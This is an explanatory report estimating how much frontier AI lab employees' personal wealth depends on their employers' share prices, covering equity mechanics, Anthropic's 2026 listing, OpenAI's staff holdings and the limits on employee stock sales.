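# How much AI lab employees' personal fortunes depend on racing and light regulation

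## What do AI lab employees own, and when does it become money?

Frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the most capable level available at the time, pay their staff partly in salary and partly in equity. Salary is a cash amount agreed in advance that doesn't depend on the company's share price. Equity is a claim on the company's own stock, and its eventual value is unknown when it is awarded. At the best-known labs, equity can easily be worth more than salary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave its roughly 4,000 employees stock compensation averaging $1.5 million each in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026.

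Investors price an AI lab's stock by what they expect the company to earn, so anything that slows AI development or restricts it by law could make the lab's employees poorer. How much poorer depends first on what they hold.

### Options, RSUs and profit units

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, regardless of what the share is worth later. If the share price is $83, someone with 1,000 options at a $3 strike price can pay $3,000 for stock worth $83,000, a gain of $80,000. If the share price were $2, they would have no reason to pay $3 per share by using the options.

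US companies normally set the strike at the value of an ordinary share on the day of the grant, so early employees of a company that has since done well hold options with very low strikes. Anthropic's offer price was $83, while the average strike was $2.91, a figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) takes from the company's prospectus, the legal document a company publishes before it sells stock to the public.

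A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to give an employee a share once the employee meets certain conditions, such as staying in the job. Because the employee pays nothing for the share, an RSU is worth something as long as the share is. A thousand RSUs are worth $83,000 at a share price of $83 and $2,000 at a price of $2.

For years, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of the options and RSUs that other companies give, according to Sherwood News. The Information described the units as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. When OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company in 2019, it said that investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and that everything above the limit would belong to the original nonprofit. A unit granted at $10 with a cap of ten times could pay its holder at most $100. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's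 entrepreneurship programme, an OpenAI speaker said that people who joined earlier got a higher cap.

OpenAI has since removed the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that employees now hold regular equity, which grows in proportion with everyone else's. The sale of staff units reported by The Information valued OpenAI at about $27 billion, when it had some 400 employees. A ten-times cap on units bought at that price would have been reached at a valuation of around $270 billion (ignoring any new units issued in between), and investors were valuing OpenAI at $500 billion by October 2025. Under the old design, once an employee had reached the cap, any further profits on those units, such as those from a very valuable future system, would have gone to the nonprofit. Ordinary shares have no cap, so OpenAI staff stand to gain more from the most ambitious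 outcomes than they would have under the 2019 structure.

### From grant to cash

Suppose a new employee of a private lab receives options to buy 40,000 shares at a strike price of $3. At first the employee can sell nothing and would forfeit all the options by leaving. The employee earns the right to keep them over a vesting schedule, which usually lasts about four years. Most schedules begin with a "cliff", which *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes as typically a year's wait for the first 25%. This employee would have no vested options after eleven months, 10,000 after twelve, and about 833 more each month after that.

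The labs have been loosening these terms as they compete for staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut the wait before employees' equity starts to vest from twelve months to six in April 2025, then told staff in December that it was abolishing the wait. The article adds that Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change that summer. Without the wait, employees secure the first part of an award sooner, but they still have to stay in the job to receive the rest.

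After four years the options have fully vested and the share price is, say, $83. Exercising them, which means paying the strike and taking the shares, costs $120,000 and yields stock worth $3.32 million. For the common type of option, US tax law treats the $3.2 million difference as income in the year of exercise, even if the employee has sold no shares. (Another type, the incentive stock option, can postpone much of the tax.) At an assumed combined rate of 45%, the tax is $1.44 million. An employee who sells everything the same day keeps $1.76 million after paying the strike and the tax.

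An employee who cannot sell, or chooses not to, is in a much riskier position. If the share price halves after the exercise, the stock is worth $1.66 million, but the employee has already spent $120,000 to exercise and still owes $1.44 million in tax, which leaves $100,000. The 50% fall has removed about 94% of what the employee would have had, before counting any relief the loss brings against later tax. This is one reason people at private companies often leave vested options unexercised for years.

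RSUs avoid most of this trouble. Employees pay no strike price, and they generally owe tax when the company delivers the shares, some of which it holds back to cover the bill. Employees must still meet a service condition, and many private companies add a second condition, a listing or a sale of the company, so that staff do not owe tax on stock that has no market. EconoTimes counted just over a billion Anthropic RSUs that had not met the service condition as of 19 November 2026, so their holders did not yet own the stock.

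The last step is finding a buyer. Employees of a private company mostly wait for a tender offer, which is an organised sale at a set price. If the company has just gone public, they wait for the lock-up, a temporary ban on sales by insiders, to end. OpenAI also makes staff wait two years before they can sell at all, according to The American Bazaar.

### Where the price comes from

A private company has no market price, so its value is based on its latest sale of shares. In a simple example from Stash's *Anthropic AI Slowdown Call* (2026), investors pay $10 billion for 10% of a company, which values the whole company at $100 billion. Nobody has paid $100 billion for the company, and it has not earned that amount.

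Real funding rounds work the same way, but investors buy a smaller share of the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Forge, a firm that trades private companies' shares, lists the main block as 70,096,048 shares at $589.01, or $41.29 billion, which is roughly 4% of the company. Multiplying that price by all of the company's shares, about 1.6 billion, gives $965 billion, though no one had offered that price for the rest. Such counts usually include shares promised to staff through options and RSUs, and the result is then called fully diluted value.

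Investors in these rounds tend to buy a better kind of share than employees hold. Forge's listing shows a liquidation preference of one times the purchase price, so if someone bought the company or wound it up, these investors could take their money back before holders of ordinary shares received anything. Pricing employees' stock at $589.01 therefore overstates its value, though probably not by much in this case. Forge puts Anthropic's total funding at about $118 billion, so the preferences would greatly reduce what employees received only if the company sold for a small fraction of $965 billion.

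A listing replaces an occasional negotiated price with a public one that changes throughout the trading day. Anthropic's stock had no public market before its offering, as the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes. In November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. The company had about eleven times as many shares by then, so the drop from $589.01 to $83 was not a loss. Here too, the price of a small part of the company, about 5%, set the price for the rest. The first trade was at $111.50, and the shares closed the second day at $88.30, as MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported. On paper, an employee's 10,000 shares went from $1,115,000 to $883,000 in two days.

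### How much a fall in the price costs

Exposure is the number of dollars an employee gains or loses when the employer's share price moves by a given percentage. S is the share price and K is the strike price. An RSU is worth S, so it gains or loses the full change in the share price. If the price falls 10% from $83, each RSU loses $8.30.

An option, if the holder had to use it today, would be worth

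max(S − K, 0)

which is the gap between price and strike when that gap is positive, and zero otherwise. What this does to exposure depends almost entirely on how K compares with S. The table takes a share at $83, an option at Anthropic's average strike, and an option that a more recent employee might hold at a strike of $80.

| | Price $83.00 | Down 10%, to $74.70 | Down 50%, to $41.50 | Up 50%, to $124.50 |
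|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share or RSU | $83.00 | $74.70 | $41.50 | $124.50 |
| Option, strike $2.91 | $80.09 | $71.79 | $38.59 | $121.59 |
| Option, strike $80 | $3.00 | $0 | $0 | $44.50 |

When the share price halves from $83, an option with a $2.91 exercise price loses $41.50, the same as a share, because the exercise price is fixed. That is a slightly larger percentage loss (52% against 50%). For most purposes, the option can be treated as a share that takes a small payment to acquire. EconoTimes puts the cost of exercising every outstanding Anthropic option at about $5.2 billion before tax. An employee with 20,000 RSUs and 50,000 of these options can therefore add them together to estimate a loss, so a 10% fall in the share price costs 70,000 times $8.30, or $581,000.

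By contrast, a 10% fall in the share price makes the $80 option worthless, but the holder loses only $3 and can't lose more if the price keeps falling. A 50% rise makes the option worth almost fifteen times as much.

The formula also leaves out possible future gains. It values an option granted at exactly today's price at zero, even though the option has years to run and the price may rise. In standard option-pricing models, the value of such an option moves by between 50 cents and a dollar for each dollar the share price moves. If a slowdown halved the share price, someone whose wealth is mostly in recent options would therefore lose little by the formula but a good deal in potential gains. Anthropic's average strike price of $2.91 suggests that few of its options are of this kind, though the average doesn't show how strike prices vary between employees.

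All these figures are before tax, and employees who have not yet paid tax on their shares lose less when the price falls. If an RSU has not vested and will be taxed at 45%, a $1 fall in the share price costs the employee 55 cents, because the government would have taken the other 45. An employee who has already paid the tax and kept the shares loses the full dollar.

### What "depends on racing" means

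An employee's fortune depends on racing, in the narrow sense used here, to the extent that it would fall if AI development slowed, other things equal. Likewise, it depends on light regulation to the extent that it would fall if rules on AI tightened. The loss would reflect both how far the slowdown or the law moved the share price and how exposed the employee was to that move. The formulas above give only the exposure. The effect on the price is much harder to know, and it may not be negative, since a rule that hurts a lab's rivals more than the lab itself could push its shares up.

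Having a financial interest doesn't mean that someone acts on it. Some people with large stakes call for caution, and Fore reports that Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

A loss can also be measured in dollars or as a share of personal wealth. Suppose an early employee has $100 million in company stock and $10 million in other assets, and a later one has $2 million in stock and $200,000 in savings. If the share price halves, the early employee loses $50 million and the later one loses $1 million. The early employee depends on the share price fifty times as much in dollars, but equally as a share of wealth, since both lose about 45%.

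By a third measure, living standards, the order reverses and the later employee is hurt more. Someone left with $60 million can live as before, while the missing $1 million may determine whether the later employee owns or rents a home in San Francisco. This measure is the hardest to quantify because it depends on what people had planned to do with the money, whether their salary continues, and how much of their stock has vested. An employee whose unvested RSUs lose half their value has lost future pay, but may never have counted on it when signing a lease.

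## How much is the employees' stock worth at each lab?

Anthropic's employees hold options and RSUs worth about $227 billion at the November 2026 offer price of $83, after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. That averages about $43 million per employee, though the typical employee probably has closer to $10 million. OpenAI's staff probably hold between $85 billion and $213 billion of stock. The range is wide because it isn't clear how much of the company they own. At Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, the people who build AI hold stock in a parent company that also sells advertising or launches rockets, which makes their stake in AI much harder to isolate.

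### Anthropic's total

Anthropic's final prospectus lists options over 1,774,342,693 shares and restricted stock units (RSUs) over another 1,026,660,010, according to EconoTimes. At $83 a share, the gross value is about $147.3 billion for the options and $85.2 billion for the RSUs. After paying the options' average strike price of $2.91 a share, holders would keep about $227.3 billion in total before tax.

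| | Shares | Value at $83 | Cost to exercise | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1,774,342,693 | $147.3 billion | $5.2 billion | $142.1 billion |
| RSUs | 1,026,660,010 | $85.2 billion | none | $85.2 billion |
| Total | 2,801,002,703 | $232.5 billion | $5.2 billion | $227.3 billion |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so the average employee's stock is worth $43.9 million before exercise costs and $42.9 million after. The difference is small because the strike prices are low. News reports mostly use the figure before exercise costs. For example, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026) gives roughly $44 million per employee.

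The choice of share count matters more for calculating what fraction of Anthropic the employees' awards represent. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes two counts from the final prospectus. About 13.22 billion shares existed after the offering, worth $1.10 trillion at $83 a share. The fully diluted count, which also includes Amazon's convertible notes and some smaller commitments, is 18.14 billion shares, worth $1.51 trillion. This is why some articles valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion and others at $1.5 trillion in the same week.

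The larger share count is the right one to divide by, because the smaller one leaves out these awards. The larger count includes options by the "treasury method", which assumes that the company uses the money from exercised options to buy back shares. At $83 a share, the $5.2 billion from exercising the options would buy back about 62 million shares, so the options add 1.71 billion shares to the count rather than 1.77 billion. Together with the RSUs, that makes 2.74 billion shares, or 15.1% of the company. Dividing the awards by the smaller count would give 21%, which overstates the employees' share by about two-fifths.

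Employees also receive Class E stock. It adds nothing to these totals because, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it carries votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights.

### How unevenly Anthropic's staff share it

The prospectus doesn't break down stock holdings by employee. The best evidence on the distribution comes from Hill, an investment firm that tracks shares in private companies. *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* (Firoz, 2026) gives the fullest account of Hill's estimates. Hill estimates that about 5,100 employees hold stock worth more than $1 million, including about 2,800 with more than $10 million and about 600 with more than $100 million. Subtracting each group from the next larger one gives the following bands.

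| Holding | Employees | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 600 | 11% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2,200 | 42% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 2,300 | 43% |
| Under $1 million | 200 | 4% |

If 2,800 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, the median employee, who ranks about 2,650th, holds just over $10 million. That is roughly a quarter of the average.

These numbers are model-based, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, which gives the count as "up to 2,800", so 2,800 is a maximum. If the true number were 2,600, the median would fall slightly below $10 million. The count of the richest employees varies by source. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, cites Hill for 598 non-founders with at least $100 million, while the CNBC estimate in Fore's earlier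 article was "at least 400".

The bands can at least be checked against the prospectus total. If people within each band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many hold between $10 million and $20 million as between $20 million and $40 million, the average is about $39 million in the second band and $3.9 million in the third. The 4,700 people below $100 million would then hold about $95 billion. That would leave $137 billion for the top 600, or about $229 million each, so 11% of the staff would hold 59% of the total.

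The 59% figure is uncertain. If everyone in the lower bands sat at the bottom of their band, the top 600 would hold about 90%. The check also assumes that Hill was modelling the same awards that the prospectus counts, but Hill may have included shares that employees already own. Still, the estimates are consistent with the prospectus, and in any plausible version a few hundred people hold a large part of the money.

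Seniority doesn't explain most of this inequality. Andrew Benson, Hill's founder and chief executive, told CNN that joining early matters more than being senior, and that people who joined in 2023 or 2024 could do much better than senior staff who arrived in 2026. This is because companies normally set an award's dollar value when they grant it, so its later value depends on how much the share price has changed since then.

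Anthropic's valuations show how strong this effect is. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. The offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion. An award of $500,000 in RSUs from March 2025 would have grown to about $12 million, and the same award from May 2026 to less than $800,000, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. A junior engineer with the first award would have much more than a director who, fourteen months later, received stock worth five or ten times as much at the time.

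Most Anthropic employees are in the less fortunate group that joined later. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its September 2026 workforce had joined within the previous 21 months. If nine-figure holdings come from joining early, most of Hill's 600 were probably among those first 1,000 or fewer employees. For someone who was there in 2024 and stayed, $100 million may be close to typical.

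### What the $43.9 million average leaves out

#### Unvested awards

None of the RSUs had vested by the listing, so $85.2 billion, or 37% of the gross total, was still future pay, averaging about $16 million per person. Some of the options have presumably not vested either, so the unearned share is probably larger than 37%.

#### People who have left

Former employees can keep options that vested while they worked at Anthropic, and the prospectus total combines theirs with those of current staff. This mostly affects options, because someone who has left usually can't meet an RSU's service condition. Benson described the number of people who have left as relatively small. If they held 5% of the option value, about $7 billion would belong to former employees, and the average for the 5,300 current staff would fall by $1.3 million.

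The headcount, by contrast, probably makes the average too high, because it dates from 30 September and Anthropic has added about 200 people a month on average since the end of 2024. If Anthropic has another 350 employees by the listing, the gross average would fall to about $41 million.

#### Shares that employees already own

The $232.5 billion includes options only until employees exercise them and RSUs only until they turn into shares. It leaves out the resulting ordinary shares, though employees are still exposed through them.

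Cameron's figures from Anthropic's registration documents give a hint of how large this may be. They show over 1.1 billion awards other than options, at least 70 million more than the RSUs in the final prospectus. A likely explanation is that some awards vested between the two counts. At $83 each, 70 million shares are worth $5.8 billion. Any shares that staff received earlier, including by exercising options, would add to this.

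#### The founders

Anthropic's seven cofounders each own between 237 million and 241 million shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who values their combined holdings at about $142 billion at $85 a share. The employee pool does not include these holdings because the founders own them as shares. The founders own about 9% of the fully diluted company, and the founders and the employee pool together account for about 24%.

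Fore puts the two groups' combined stock at roughly $433 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. That agrees with the share counts, which give $272 billion for the awards and about $162 billion for the founders. Fore's other figure, closer to $350 billion at a price of about $88, doesn't match the share counts, because the same holdings would have been worth about $392 billion at that price.

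Each founder sold less than 2% of their holding when Anthropic listed, and received about $280 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that each sold 3.38 million shares. Anthropic (2026) stated that selling stockholders sold 23,648,646 shares in the offering, which is exactly 3,378,378 for each of the seven founders, so no other employees seem to have sold in the offering itself.

The founders' pledges to give 80% of their equity to charity are not legally binding, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of the filing. If the founders honor the pledges, each will keep about $4 billion at the $85 share price, and the charities will bear four-fifths of any loss from a fall in that price. Even then, a founder's personal exposure will be about 400 times the median employee's.

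#### Tax

At the 45% tax rate assumed earlier, the $227.3 billion shrinks to about $125 billion, the average to $23.6 million and the median to roughly $5.5 million. These figures are rough because tax rates depend on where employees live, what kind of options they have and whether they give stock away before selling. But they are a better guide to what employees could eventually spend than the pre-tax average of $43.9 million.

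### Anthropic's share price since the listing

The awards cover 2.8 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by $2.8 billion, or about $528,000 per employee on average.

The first row of the table below shows the offer price, and the rest follow the stock to 3 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the stock reached a record $123.18 that day before closing lower. The low point and the 30 November close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). All totals are before exercise costs and use the same award counts and headcount.

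| | Share price | Employees' awards | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $272.2 billion | $51.4 million |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 | $249.0 billion | $47.0 million |
| Low, week of 23 November | $73.85 | $206.9 billion | $39.0 million |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $298.2 billion | $56.3 million |
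| Close, 2 December | $111.78 | $313.1 billion | $59.1 million |
| Close, 3 December | $119.68 | $335.2 billion | $63.2 million |

Anthropic's stock fell 8.5% to $88.91 on 20 November, its second day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. (MarketWatch reported a price of $88.30, which would be a fall of 9.1%.) The drop of $8.26 a share cut the value of employees' awards by $23.1 billion, an average of $4.4 million per employee.

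Few people lost close to the average amount. An employee whose stock was worth $10 million at the offer price, which is close to Hill's median, has the equivalent of about 120,000 shares and lost about $1 million, or $550,000 after tax. Each founder lost about $2 billion. For many employees, the drop reversed only part of the previous day's gain, since the stock was still $5.91 above the offer price.

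Much of the loss may have come from a general retreat from technology stocks rather than anything specific to Anthropic. The Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its worst week since the early days of Covid in 2020.

The following week, the stock fell to about $82.79 at the last close before Thanksgiving, just below the offer price, then gained 45% in little more than a week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports a 10.98% rise on 27 November, and its *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports a 15.86% rise on 30 November. Removing both gains from the 30 November close of $106.45 gives the pre-holiday price.

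The employees' awards gained $128 billion on paper between their lowest point and the 3 December close, an average of $24 million per employee. No one at Anthropic had to do anything different to get this gain, and a similar fall could erase it as quickly.

Hill's distribution is also out of date because of the higher price. At $119.68, anyone who had more than about $69 million at the offer price now has over $100 million, so more than 600 people must be above that line. The median would be about $14 million or $15 million.

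However, employees have reduced their exposure by selling stock. Dina's article puts early staff's sales at $25 billion. If all of that stock came from the awards in the prospectus, each $1 change in the share price would now change the value of the remaining awards by roughly $2.5 billion instead of $2.8 billion.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is still private, so an estimate of its employees' stock has to start from the company's valuation and the fraction that staff own. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion, according to the news digest Your AI Reference (2026).

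The share of OpenAI that employees own is hard to estimate. When the company restructured in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. Other investors and current and former employees shared the remaining 47%. If the $852 billion valuation includes the money raised in March, the new investors bought about 14% of the company. That would have reduced the 47% to about 40%, worth $343 billion, and the employees' stock is an unknown part of that.

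| Staff's share of OpenAI | Value at $852 billion | Average across 4,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $85 billion | $21 million |
| 15% | $128 billion | $32 million |
| 25% | $213 billion | $53 million |

It would be surprising if employees held much less than 10% of a company that has paid its researchers largely in equity for years. If they held more than 25%, less than two-fifths of the $343 billion would be left for all the outside investors, excluding Microsoft, who came in before March.

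The Anthropic figures give some reason to favour the upper half of the range. Anthropic's outstanding awards make up 15% of the company, or about 24% with its founders' shares included. The 24% figure is the closer comparison because an ownership figure for OpenAI's staff would normally include founders who still work there and stock that employees already own outright. But the companies have different histories, and OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft together took more than half of its equity before anyone else had a share.

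Employees' stakes can also be estimated from their stock compensation. Fortune reported an average of $1.5 million per employee for 2025, which is one year's pay in stock, not an employee's total holdings. Across roughly 4,000 people, that comes to $6 billion, or 0.7% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and at $730 billion in March, excluding the new money, so awards priced at the October valuation had gained up to 46%. A 46% gain would raise the $6 billion to nearly $9 billion. Even four years of awards at that value would total about $35 billion, well below the bottom of the range.

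Most of the staff's wealth must therefore come from older awards. By March 2026 OpenAI was worth more than thirty times its $27 billion valuation when staff sold units in the early sale. New shares have diluted the early holders, but their units have still gained far more value, proportionally, than anything granted in 2025. A recent hire who receives $1.5 million of stock a year could easily hold stock worth a tenth of the average in the table.

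The estimate for OpenAI is wide mainly because the staff's ownership share is uncertain. The highest plausible share is two and a half times the lowest, and each percentage point is worth $8.5 billion, or $2.1 million per employee. Headcount affects only the average per employee, which falls to between $14 million and $36 million if OpenAI has grown to 6,000 people since 2025. Former employees also own some of the stock, and their part may be larger than at Anthropic because OpenAI is older and has had many well-known departures.

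The valuation is also nine months old, and the estimate doesn't account for OpenAI's August 2026 stock buyback. A 10% change in OpenAI's value would change its employees' holdings by between $8.5 billion and $21 billion. The same percentage change at Anthropic, starting from $83, would change its employees' holdings by $23 billion.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind has no stock of its own. Its staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta's AI researchers likewise receive shares in Meta. The formula for their exposure needs an extra term. Let H be the value of someone's stock, w the fraction of the parent's value that depends on frontier AI, and d the percentage by which that part falls. If the rest of the company keeps its value, the employee loses

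H × w × d

If the AI part of a company halved in value, an employee with $2 million of stock would lose $200,000 where AI makes up 20% of the company's value (w = 20%), and $1 million where the company only does AI. The 20% is only an illustration. Nobody trades the AI part of Alphabet or Meta separately, and its value isn't independent of the rest of the company, because AI features help sell advertising and cloud services, and data centre costs reduce the profits from both.

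DeepMind employees who hold Alphabet stock have a small indirect stake in Anthropic, a competitor. Google owned about 1.77 billion Anthropic shares after the offering, or 13.4% of those outstanding, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is almost exactly as many shares as the options of Anthropic's entire workforce cover. At $83 each, Google's shares were worth $147 billion. Dina lists Alphabet among six US companies worth more than Anthropic's $1.6 trillion. The largest of the six, Apple, was worth $5.12 trillion, so the Anthropic shares made up between 3% and 9% of Alphabet's value. If Anthropic's success hurt DeepMind, gains on these shares would offset a little of an Alphabet shareholder's loss.

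SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok, and listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, more than Anthropic's. About 4,400 of SpaceX's 22,000 employees (20%) became millionaires, according to Firoz, compared with 96% at Anthropic.

Much of the gap comes from the difference in company value per employee, which was about $80 million for SpaceX and about $284 million for Anthropic at the listing. If SpaceX's staff also owned 15% of the company in awards, which is a guess, they would average about $12 million each. The count of 4,400 millionaires implies only that staff hold at least $4.4 billion in total. SpaceX's workforce also includes people who build rockets and run a satellite network. Their stock would keep much of its value if AI progress slowed, as would an xAI researcher's SpaceX shares.

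There is too little data on Chinese labs for a comparable estimate. DeepSeek is private and does not publish the number of employee stock awards. Huawei, which develops AI models as well as chips, is unusual because its employees own nearly all of it through an internal scheme, at a price that follows the company's book value. Their shares gain value as profits accumulate. Unlike Anthropic's staff, they don't suddenly become richer or poorer when investors change their expectations of future AI.

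### The labs compared

The Anthropic awards below are after exercise costs and, like everything else in the table, before tax.

| | Employees' stock | Headcount | Average | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, at $83 | $227 billion | 5,300 | $43 million (median perhaps $10 million) | Good for the total, from the prospectus; modelled for the median |
| Anthropic staff, at $119.68 | $330 billion | 5,300 | $62 million (median perhaps $14 million) | As above, before deducting stock sold since the listing |
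| Anthropic founders, at $83 | $139 billion | 7 | $20 billion | Good, from reported shareholdings |
| OpenAI, at $852 billion | $85 billion to $213 billion | About 4,000 in 2025 | $21 million to $53 million | Weak, because the ownership share is an assumption |
| SpaceX, including xAI | At least $4.4 billion | 22,000 | Unknown | Weak, from a count of millionaires |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No separate figures; staff hold Alphabet stock |
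| Meta's AI staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No separate figures; staff hold Meta stock |
| Chinese labs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Too little data for an estimate |

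## How much of this wealth can employees sell or spread?

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have so far sold only a small part of their stock. OpenAI's staff have sold about $16 billion and probably still hold between $78 billion and $206 billion. While Anthropic was private, its staff sold less than OpenAI's. When Anthropic listed, its staff could sell at most 10% of what they held, and they can't sell more until the company's 2026 results come out.

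### Sales before a listing

These are the main tender offers that the two labs have organised.

| Sale | Amount sold | Company valuation | Buyer | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | Current and former staff |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unknown | $61.5 billion | Anthropic | Current and former staff with two years' service |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff |
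| Anthropic, early 2026 | Below the $5 billion to $6 billion on offer | $350 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff with one year's service |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | Current and former staff |

The OpenAI amounts come from 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Wilson (2026), citing The Information in *AI liquidity*, counts at least eight OpenAI employee share sales in the five years to June 2026, which paid employees more than $9 billion. The August sale brings the total to about $16 billion, more than four-fifths of it from the two most recent sales.

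Wilson puts the planned valuation for OpenAI's August sale at $730 billion, which reflects the same share price as the March funding round but excludes the money raised in it. Likewise, TechBriefly's *Anthropic initiates 6 billion share sale at 350 billion valuation* (2026) explains that the $350 billion valuation for Anthropic's sale matched a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion including the new money.

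赵's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI bought employees' shares in August with money from its own balance sheet. The sale is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI was worth that month, because the company reused the price from March and no outside investor had to agree that it was still right.

Labs also limit how much each person can sell. CNBC reported in 2024 that OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million each, and The Information reported that Anthropic's 2025 buyback limited each person to 20% of their equity or $2 million, whichever was lower. The caps for later sales are unknown. A dollar cap most restricts the people with the largest stakes. Under a $10 million limit, someone with $200 million of stock could sell only 5% of it.

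### Why Anthropic's staff sold less than investors wanted

In early 2026, outside investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of Anthropic stock, but employees sold less than that. One possible reason, which 金融界 attributes to The Information, is that some employees expected to do better by waiting for the listing. They were right, since at the offer price in November a share was worth roughly three times what the investors had paid, adjusted for the stock Anthropic had issued in between.

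Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. According to CNBC, the company authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but staff sold only $6.6 billion.

Many employees seem to have thought the price was too low. Someone with nearly all their wealth in one company has a good reason to sell some of it at the market price, so a person who declines probably expects the price to rise. That would fit with employees expecting AI to become far more capable.

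Other explanations don't require such optimism. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so perhaps 1,000 to 1,400 current staff had the required year of service. Leaving out former staff, they would have had to sell an average of about $3.5 million to $6 million each to reach $5 billion to $6 billion. If the $2 million cap from 2025 had still applied, they could have sold at most $2.8 billion in total. Investors probably wouldn't have committed twice that amount under such a low cap, but even a higher one could have kept the largest holders from selling as much as they wanted.

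Tax may also have discouraged some employees from selling. Those who had recently exercised their options could cut their tax bill by keeping the shares for more than a year, and those who planned to give stock to charity had a reason not to sell it first. Others may have already taken out enough cash in 2025.

Anthropic hasn't published the size of the shortfall, which would help to separate these explanations. Wilson estimates that early employees and investors at both labs had sold $14 billion of stock by June 2026. OpenAI's staff received $9 billion of that, which leaves at most about $5 billion for Anthropic's staff and for early investors in either company. Anthropic's employees could have sold $4.5 billion or $2 billion, and only the lower figure would be much of a sign of confidence.

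### What Anthropic's staff could sell at the listing

Only Anthropic and its seven founders sold stock in the offering, and the founders sold about $1.96 billion of it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that one director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, for about $5 million.

Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Anthropic's lock-up releases stock in stages, whereas lock-ups traditionally last about 180 days and release everything at once.

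| Date | Who can sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders | 10% of the group's stock, up to 315 million shares |
| 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February | Larger holders | 303 million shares on each of the first two dates, 353 million on each of the last two |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Employees, among others | Another 35% of employees' stock; 1.7 billion shares across all holders |
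| About mid-May 2027 | Founders | 29% of their stock |
| In stages after later results | Remaining holders | The rest, over about a year |

The share counts come from MarketWatch, and the employee and founder percentages come from Novaknown. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual.

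The 10% limit can also be used to roughly estimate the group's holdings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the limit applied to all of the group's locked-up securities together, so if 315 million shares are 10%, the group has about 3.15 billion. Options and RSUs account for 2.8 billion of those. The other 350 million or so are probably shares these people already own outright, worth about $29 billion at $83 each. Some of that belongs to directors and former employees.

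Much of that stock is still unvested, so an employee who held only RSUs could sell nothing on the first day. If the 10% applied to everything they held, an employee with $10 million of stock, $3 million of it vested, could sell $1 million, or a third of their vested stock.

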